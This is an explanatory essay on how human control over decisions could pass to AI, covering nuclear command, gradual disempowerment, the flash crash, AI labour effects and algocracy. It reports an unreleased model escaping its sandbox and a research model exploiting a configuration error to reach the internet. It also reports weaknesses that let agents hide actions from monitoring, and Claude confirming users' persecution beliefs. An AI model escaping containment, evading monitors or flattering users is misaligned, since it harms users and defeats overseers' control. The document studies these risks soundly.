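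The outcome is poor evidence about the moral arguments, because countries that make these weapons have military reasons to oppose limits whether or not the arguments are sound. It does show that wide agreement that people should make such decisions is not enough to ensure that they do.

### Nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, the presidents of two rival powers, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

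The tests of reliability and reversibility are enough to support this agreement, without a theory of consciousness or respect. Nobody can reverse a launch or collect a long enough record of a system's performance, since showing with 95% confidence that it wrongly reports an attack in fewer than one in 1,000 alarms would take about 3,000 alarms in a row without an error. Simulations can supply that many alarms, but only of the kinds that someone thought to simulate.

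A simulation might leave out the kind of judgment that Stanislav Petrov made during a real alarm. In September 1983, when he was the officer on duty, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov judged the alarm false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. Investigators later confirmed that he was right and found that the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. A single case can't show that officers usually judge alarms better than machines, but Petrov's reasoning resembles Meehl's broken-leg example because he used a plain fact that the system did not take into account.

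The Lima statement is not a treaty, has no provision for inspections and doesn't define control. Both governments probably found it easy to accept because neither wanted to give up the decision. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so software may still analyse the warnings and recommend a response. If a president has eight minutes to decide and accepts a recommendation that no one has time to examine, a person has made the decision only in Moor's narrow sense.

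## How control can pass without anyone deciding

A bank could hand its lending over to software without anyone deciding that it should. One year it adds a recommendation to the clerk's screen, the next it lets the recommendation take effect unless she objects, and later it doesn't replace two clerks who retire. Each manager has a sensible reason for one small change, and nobody tests the resulting arrangement. Several writers think whole societies could lose control to machines in the same way.

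### From Butler to Joy

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, sent a newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals or plants, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people well, because they would need people to feed and repair them. Butler urged his readers to destroy every machine at once, and said that if they found this impossible, it would prove their servitude had already begun.

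Butler's test is too broad because it is based only on dependence. People couldn't give up wheat either without mass starvation, but wheat doesn't control them. Dependence on a machine threatens human control only if the machine also makes choices, which the steam engines of 1863 did not.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed game-playing programs in his 1960 *Science* article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". He argued that a learning machine could develop strategies its programmers had not foreseen and act on them faster than people could judge them. People might still be able to criticise its actions in principle, but only when it was too late. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they can't stop in time should be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they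 want.

Samuel, whose checkers program was one of Wiener's examples, published a refutation in *Science* the same year. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from those by rules the programmer wrote.

Samuel was right about his program, but Wiener's warning applies even to a machine without a will. A lending agent that a bank rewards for loans signed could approve thousands of bad ones before anyone checked, just by carrying out its instruction. Samuel's reply is also weaker for current AI models, which learn mostly from examples.

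Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, added dependence to the argument in his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He discussed a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and injured many more. Joy had read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found it troubling before he saw who wrote it. He called Kaczynski criminally insane but thought this piece of reasoning deserved an answer.

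Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". If people did keep control, he expected a small elite to control the machines and no longer need everyone else.

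Control can pass to machines in several steps: competition rewards those who delegate, decisions happen too fast for people to intervene, skills and institutions adapt, and going back becomes too difficult. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### Competition

An opinion article published by NDTV Profit argues that a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does, so people may give up control because it makes economic sense. Suppose two banks compete, and each can keep its clerks or let software decide alone. One bank's yearly profit depends on both choices:

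| | Rival keeps its clerks | Rival uses software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps its clerks | $10 million | $6 million |
| Bank uses software alone | $13 million | $8 million |

The bank earns more with software alone, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both banks drop their clerks and earn $8 million each, although both would have preferred the $10 million each earned before.

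This result depends on the numbers. Software has to be cheaper after the bank pays for checking and mistakes, and for much paid work it still isn't. A regulator can also change the numbers. If it fined each bank $4 million for lending without human review, using software alone would earn $9 million or $4 million, and keeping the clerks would be the better choice in both cases. But banks abroad may not pay the fine.

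Competition penalizes some bad delegation, since a bank loses money if its software approves too many bad loans. It does much less to protect people outside the firm, such as a freelancer wrongly refused a loan. So competition pushes firms to delegate, but the pressure is strongest where nobody holds them responsible for the harm they do to others. The pressure also works slowly. Fewer than a quarter of American firms used AI at all in early 2026.

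### Speed and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission published an account of this "flash crash" that September. At 2:32 p.m. on the day of the crash, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

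That rule created a feedback loop. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next, and if they exchanged 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, even if the extra trading came from people trying to get rid of what it had just sold them. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

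At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, their price steadied and began to rise, but many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from normal.

The causes are still disputed. The exchange's owner questioned how much the large sale mattered, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that prosecutors said contributed to the crash. Under any of these explanations, people could not have checked each trade and stopped the bad ones.

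The crash supports Wiener's claim about single actions, but it also shows that people can limit a machine that is too fast for them. They had decided in advance, when they had time to think, what should trigger a pause. Regulators later extended automatic pauses to individual shares.

A pause works well in a futures market because every trade passes through an exchange, a falling price is an obvious warning, and the exchange can cancel trades afterwards. AI agents that write to customers and sign contracts for thousands of firms don't pass through any shared system like an exchange. The NDTV Profit article warns that the next crisis may come from thousands of agents that each do what they were designed to do but interact in ways nobody anticipated. Firms could still build pauses into their own agents, for example by capping how much money an agent may commit in an hour.

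### Skills, judgement and institutions

Being able to stop a machine is of little use if nobody can do its work. Studies of doctors and pilots suggest that people can lose skills they stop practising, but don't show how long the loss lasts. Institutions may also phase out human judgement without anyone intending harm. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once automated systems allocate resources, human deliberation starts to look like a cost, and institutions that see it as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it.

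A welfare office that judges its staff by cases closed per day will count an hour of careful thought as a delay. If software closes the same cases in seconds, the office will redesign its forms for the software and stop training caseworkers. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper is about future systems and offers an argument, not measurements. Institutions also deliberately keep some slow human procedures, such as jury trials and repeated votes on a bill, because people value them for more than speed.

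Some direct evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. AI classifiers rated how serious the risk was in each conversation, so the researchers did not have to read private chats.

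The researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and of actions against the user's values in about one in 6,000. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send word for word.

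At the first of these rates, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 severe cases of that kind daily. But the study measured risk from the text of conversations, and the researchers couldn't see what most users later believed or did. Sharma and colleagues also point out that deferring to an AI is not in itself a problem. For example, following good advice about a leaking tap does no harm.

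The users' ratings are more worrying than the overall rates, because users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Training models to win approval could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers also found that the risk had become more common over time, though they couldn't establish why. The study shows that people don't always object when an AI weakens their judgement, which removes one of the signals that might lead a company to stop. It doesn't show that societies are losing control.

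### The cost of going back

After these changes, an organisation may keep a machine that it would never have chosen to install. Suppose a bank saves $800,000 a year by letting software decide loans, then discovers that the software's mistakes cost it $1.5 million a year. Going back to clerks would save $700,000 a year. If the old clerks still work there and retraining them costs $200,000, the bank recovers that money in under four months. If it has to recruit and train a new department for $5 million, recovering the money takes more than seven years, and a manager who expects to leave in three years will probably keep the software.

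The bank still has the right to go back to having clerks judge applications. The software is equally bad in both cases, and only the cost of replacing it has changed. The bank could have kept that cost down by keeping a few clerks on the work, but their wages would have looked like waste in every year that the software worked well.

Kaczynski's argument requires giving up machines to become so difficult throughout society that nobody can do it. That is a much stronger claim, because a society rarely has to abandon all its machines at once. It can replace one bank's software while other banks keep using theirs. The claim is more plausible if most organisations rely on the same few AI models, since they would then have to replace those models at the same time.

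### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known recent account of how these pressures connect across a whole society is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that people could permanently lose their influence through small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. In its account, large systems serve people partly because of explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because of an implicit control, since these systems have always needed people to run them.

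Firms need workers and pay them wages. Workers spend the wages on what they want, so firms produce it. If AI does the work, that income disappears, and firms may instead produce for whoever or whatever controls the money.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that loses their cooperation can't collect its revenue or enforce its orders. Suppose taxes on wages fall from 80% of a state's revenue to 10%, and a few AI companies pay most of the rest. Citizens could still vote, but a general strike would hardly affect the budget, and the government would have more to fear from a company moving abroad. Some states that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since they depend little on their citizens' taxes and give citizens little say in government.

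Culture has also depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas without that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues think losses in one area would worsen losses in others. Companies that earned most of the money could pay for media that favoured further automation, and voters persuaded by it would elect governments that allowed more automation. In their account, people are at risk because the systems around them stop needing them, whereas Butler had found some comfort in the thought that machines would always need people.

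The claim about states is the easiest to check against history, and the evidence is mixed. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. So a state can keep serving its citizens after it stops needing their taxes. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and we don't know what happens when a state needs them for none of these, because no country has reached that point.

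### Who would lose power

The fullest critique is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The notes accept that human wages may disappear but point out that people would still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition from newly built ones could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Humans would still hold the wealth, though it would be concentrated among a few of them.

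The author makes a similar argument about culture and the state. AI may produce most films and articles, but people with money will choose which to pay for. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies are few enough to negotiate with each other. If their AI systems are truthful, these leaders will learn in advance that they are about to lose control, and they have strong reasons to prevent it. The author guesses that, if researchers solve misalignment, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

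A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied to similar objections online that ownership gives less control than it seems to. Shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing, and many chief executives don't understand most of it either. Competition could push real decisions to AI systems even if the law gave those systems no rights. A chief executive who sees her company doing harm to keep up with its rivals can close a department, but she can't stop the rivals. David Duvenaud, another co-author, compares today's owners with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

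A critic in the same discussion answered that shareholders don't need to understand a company to profit from it, and asked how they would lose their purchasing power. The replies don't give a concrete answer, and neither does Duvenaud's comparison. The comparison shows that an elite can lose its position even when it can see what is happening, which is a reason for today's owners to worry. But the aristocrats lost ground to factory owners and merchants, who were also people, so it isn't an example of power passing to no human at all.

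*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* tries to fill this gap with a story in which AI systems don't seek power but are still somewhat misaligned. Companies sell assistants that flatter their users, because users prefer them. People who give their AI systems more freedom grow richer than people who don't, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Truthful assistants still exist, but most people deny that they are more truthful, and take warnings from people who use truthful assistants as attacks on their own status. Eventually, an owner has to let AI systems spend more than 99% of his resources on the systems' own aims to compete at all. The author finds this story coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely, partly because people could set millions of AI systems to work on the remaining misalignment.

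On present evidence, the critics are probably right that some humans would keep power. But people who live on wages and own no shares would lose income and political influence either way. Kaczynski had also listed this outcome, in which a small elite keeps control. The remaining disagreement is mostly about misalignment. Owners keep power if AI systems reliably do what they want, but the critics accept that if the systems don't, competition could make the problem much worse.

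The critics also question whether handing over decisions is bad. If an AI system is wiser than the people it serves and has the same goals, refusing its help could be a serious mistake. This is a fair point, but people would need a way to check that the system's goals still matched their own, and that requires some of the independence they would be giving up.

A gradual process also gives people time to react, and *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that they will understand the problem better once it begins and can respond then. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption. So it matters whether companies can and do interrupt that progress.

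### OpenAI's pause

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

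During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this on 23 October and said it had barred internet access during training.

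OpenAI halted its most valuable research while its rivals carried on, before anyone had shown that the September incident caused serious harm. This is good evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible.

The pause is weaker evidence that people could stop AI once they depended on it. Eleven days is short, and the company chose when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. The company said it resumed training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, so the pause probably disrupted customers little. A bank that receives 200,000 loan applications a year would get about 6,000 in 11 days, and without its software or enough clerks it would have to leave them all unanswered. Even inside AI companies, stopping may become more disruptive. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, so a ban on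 using the models there would interrupt far more work than it would have in February.

A company also has to notice a problem before it can stop. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

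Organisations that rely on AI could test more directly whether they can still work without it. Hospitals test their backup generators before the power fails. A bank could likewise switch off its lending software for one day a year and count how many applications its staff can still decide.

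## What writers expect for work, politics and personal freedom

Handing work over to machines, whether deliberately or in small steps, can affect people's incomes, their influence over government and their practice in making choices. Some forecasts assume only that machines will do many tasks while people keep the rest. Others assume that machines will be able to do nearly everything, and today's labour market is poor evidence for or against those forecasts.

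### Lost tasks and new ones

Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose work on automation also uses the cost condition, explain its effect on wages by three forces. Machines displace workers from some tasks, which lowers the demand for labour. Cheaper production makes the economy richer, which raises the demand for work that people still do. New tasks, such as maintaining the machines or designing products that were once too expensive to make, give people other work. In a simplified version of their model, where each task receives a fixed share of spending, the average wage is

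w = (1 − s) × Y / L

where s is the share of tasks that machines do, Y is total output and L is the number of workers. Suppose 100 workers live in an economy that produces $10 million a year, and machines do 40% of the tasks. The average wage is $60,000. If machines take over another 10% of the tasks and output stays the same, it falls to $50,000. Output has to grow by 20%, to $12 million, to bring it back to $60,000. If people then invent enough new tasks for themselves to reduce the machines' share to 45%, the wage rises to $66,000.

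In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated two of these forces for the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year, and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the reduction from displacement grew to about 0.70% a year, while the contribution of new tasks fell to about 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in the share of income that industries paid to workers, so the estimates depend on their model. Autor and colleagues (2024) looked at jobs more directly in *New Frontiers* and found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

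Optimists conclude that new work will appear again. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which lower wages make inventing tasks for people more profitable, partly supports them. But AI that learns quickly might take over new tasks as soon as they appear.

### Young workers and AI

The most discussed recent evidence, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), concerns people at the start of their careers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and ranks occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up the work. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19%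 lower than if it had grown as it did elsewhere. A year earlier this gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly had Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them. Where people mostly used it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. The researchers found no sign of widespread displacement, since total employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

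The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP records. When the researchers allowed for each occupation's share of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that graduates face some problem unrelated to AI, or that AI affects graduates' work the most.

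Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in juniors' share of new hires, because it makes beginners harder to train and supervise. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted the fall when considered separately, but when both were considered together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared. They estimate that, compared with construction carpenters, who can rarely work from home, remote work had switched about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts from junior to senior by 2025.

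The timing also favours remote work over AI as the explanation, since juniors' share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. But Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the two causes may be connected. When managers divide a junior's job into pieces that someone can do at home, they also make those pieces easier to give to a machine.

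When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the ADP records, the 18-point difference shrank only to 15 points. The conflict is hard to resolve because the same occupations tend to rank high on both AI and remote work, so the results depend heavily on the few that rank high on only one. The two studies also measure different things. Lambert and Schindler look at juniors' share of new hires, so they would find no effect if AI reduced the hiring of juniors and seniors equally.

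Vacancies in France follow a somewhat similar pattern. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes an indicator that compares occupations within the same sector. Occupations ten percentage points more exposed to AI had 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since the release of ChatGPT. The shortfall was 14% for jobs requiring less than a year's experience and 16% for those requiring more than four years, a difference that could be due to chance. This is compatible with the American payroll records, because experienced people can keep their jobs while vacancies for others like them disappear.

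Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. However, a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed, so occupations exposed to AI could still be hiring fewer beginners.

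European studies also disagree. In Germany, full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 14% from late 2022, while employment across all ages in those occupations grew by 1.8%, according to Reuters' *Ifo* (2026). Bertheau (2026), in *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*, reports that permanent hires of French people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. But Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the union. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that between 2022 and 2025, hiring rates fell from 17.9% to 15.9% among people under 30 and from 10.2% to 8.9% among those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional drop for the older group.

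### What employers report

An OECD survey published in December 2026 asked more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries about AI. According to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026), 11% of the firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of the firms not using it. Another 39% of the firms using AI had added staff. A third of the firms that used AI and cut staff said AI had played some part, which is fewer than 4% of all the firms using AI.

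Firms can also replace people without dismissing anyone. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) describes interviews by Anthropic's economists with staff at 58 American companies that use Anthropic's products. Only two companies had put someone out of work by automating their job, but about two thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut back on contractors, many of them abroad, who would not appear in American payroll records. The companies are not a representative sample, and as Anthropic's customers they probably use AI more than most.

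Announced job cuts look more dramatic. American employers blamed AI for 121,401 of them in the first ten months of 2026, about a fifth of the total, but for only 1,265 in October. These counts depend on the reasons employers give, and a company may cite AI rather than admit that its sales are weak.

The studies are good evidence that hiring has slowed in occupations exposed to AI, especially for young people in the United States, but they don't establish how much of the slowdown AI caused. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, worries about what happens if most firms rely on AI and experienced staff instead of hiring beginners. That choice may be sensible for a single firm, but if most make it, few people will gain the experience those firms will later need.

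### Wages if machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled full automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume machines gradually master harder ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever, because each worker has more and more capital to work with. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than the economy accumulates capital to employ them.

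Wages collapse in the model under full automation because people compete with machines at every task. Suppose a clerk assesses eight loan applications an hour. If a machine can assess them equally well for ten cents each, no bank will pay her more than 80 cents an hour. Under partial automation, she could move to work that machines can't do, but under full automation the cost of a machine limits her pay in every job. Restrepo reaches a similar result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), where wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

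In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith argues that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at everything, provided that computing power stayed scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can either assess 100 loan applications or earn $500 in drug research. Using it for loans costs $5 per application in lost research income, so a bank could still pay a clerk who assesses eight applications an hour up to $40 an hour. This principle, called comparative advantage, also explains why a lawyer who types quickly may still employ a typist.

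The argument is valid, but it shows only that the clerk would earn some wage, which might be too low to live on. If companies built so many chips that an extra hour of computing was worth $10, her wage would fall back to 80 cents. Smith's case is therefore stronger if chips stay scarce for a long time than if machines can build more machines cheaply. People might also pay extra for human work, as they do for live music, but that alone seems unlikely to employ most of the population.

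Low wages need not mean poverty, because the economy would produce more than before. People could live on income from shares, or on taxes on the machines' owners. They would then need political influence to secure and keep that income.

### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher accepts that governments may make better public decisions by relying on algorithms, but he worries that the decisions will lack legitimacy. In his view, legitimacy requires good results and also that people can take part in public decisions and understand how officials reach them. The algorithms that predict best are often the hardest to understand, so a government that wants better results has a reason to choose systems that its citizens can't follow or challenge.

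Danaher adapts this from the philosopher David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that experts don't gain the right to rule just by knowing best, because others can reasonably reject their authority. Danaher thinks an algorithm may have the same problem, however good its record.

Danaher distinguishes two obstacles to understanding how these systems reach decisions. An agency may hide its method, as SCHUFA did when it withheld the weights in its credit scores, and a disclosure law can fix that. But a method may also be so complex that publishing it helps nobody. He considers resisting such systems or accommodating them, for example through human review or technology that helps people understand more, and doubts that either approach will fully work.

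In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) answer this kind of worry by arguing that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people, since nobody can inspect an official's brain and officials' explanations often leave out their real reasons. This is a fair reply to a demand for complete transparency. It is less effective against the worry that people will lose the means to contest decisions, because a citizen can cross-examine an official or help vote the official's superiors out of office.

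Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how much those means matter. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. The system divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight. If someone earned $2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income, the system would treat her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work. To dispute the debt, she might have to find payslips from years earlier. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully raise a debt in this way, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$720 million.

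The scheme failed citizens because it made them prove their innocence and gave them little help doing so. Opacity in Danaher's sense was not the problem, since anyone could have understood the calculation. One agency and a simple formula were enough to cause this harm, so the threat does not depend on full takeover.

### Rulers who need fewer people

A government that loses public consent still needs soldiers and officials to follow its orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing people who might refuse. If 50 engineers controlled machines that did the work of 10,000 soldiers, a plotter would have far fewer people to win over.

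*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument to taxes and labour, but that part applies only if machines replace most workers. A coup could become a danger while most people still had jobs, because machines would need to replace only enough of the army and police to carry it out.

Existing evidence concerns AI that helps officials rather than replacing them. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This makes it plausible that AI can help a government hold power without the public's consent, though the police still had to act on the results.

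History also gives reasons to doubt that rulers share power only when they need people. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it did not depend on them as soldiers. Governments can also preserve some of the restraint that came from rulers needing people to use force. They can require several independent people to authorise it, and have developers build military systems that refuse clearly illegal orders. Testing would be needed to find out whether such systems refuse reliably, and a ruler who controlled the developers could have the refusals removed.

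### Leisure and purpose

John Maynard Keynes was hopeful about a future with less work. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", he predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a century and might work only 15 hours a week. He thought their lasting problem would be using their freedom well, and he feared that people raised to strive would find this hard.

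Keynes's forecast of income growth in Britain and the United States was roughly right, but full-time employees there still usually work 35 to 40 hours a week. Many people used their higher productivity to buy more instead of working less, and others could not afford to cut their hours. So machines that raise output do not by themselves bring leisure. Even if machines took over all work, people would need an income other than wages to enjoy the free time.

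Danaher defends a life without paid work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that the labour market gives employers too much power over workers, distributes income unfairly and takes over people's free time, and that individuals can do little about this alone. He imagines people pursuing games instead of working. He uses "games" in a broad sense, meaning activities whose difficulties people accept for their own sake. Climbing a mountain, for example, is still an achievement even if a helicopter could have taken the climber to the top.

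Critics reply that people also want to be needed, and games rarely meet that want. The best-known evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed around 1930. The sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the unemployed villagers became passive, and even borrowed fewer library books although they had more time to read. A 2020 study by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found that large lottery prizes made Swedish winners more satisfied with their lives for years. Neither study shows how a whole society with enough money and no jobs would feel, because the villagers were poor and had lost their work against their will, and many of the lottery winners kept working.

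### Practice in choosing

Danaher worries that automation could make people passive outside work too. John Stuart Mill made a related point in *On Liberty* (1859), comparing mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. He thought that someone who lets others choose her plan of life does not develop the judgement to choose one herself. An AI assistant could have the same effect by doing many small tasks for someone, such as picking a meal, answering a friend and shortlisting flats.

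Research on professional skills makes it plausible that people who leave choices to machines will get worse at making them, but there is little direct evidence about everyday choices. In one of the more relevant studies, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and found that those who had relied more on GPS had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. They retested only 13 of the drivers three years later, and skill at finding a route is easier to measure than skill at deciding how to live.

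Delegating some choices to machines can leave people more time for other choices. A person who lets software pay her bills and compare insurance may think harder about whether to change careers. She loses more if she also lets the software make that decision, because a career is partly a way of finding out what she values. She could lose the habit of choosing even if machines take over only some tasks and she still works full time.

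Moor recognised the pleasure and freedom of deciding for oneself, but he also thought that carefully delegating decisions to computers might create "a much more humane society", since machines might make some of the most humane decisions. In his view, dehumanisation can result from letting computers make decisions that people should make, but also from keeping for people decisions that computers should make. Making a family wait six weeks for a person to approve a plainly valid welfare claim, for instance, is no more humane than letting a computer approve it.

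This hope depends on people continuing to question machines' competence, and Moor warned that economic incentives could easily stop them. Robodebt's designers expected large savings and used income records to look for people the government had overpaid. An agency with a different aim could use similar records to find people who qualify for help but have never claimed it.
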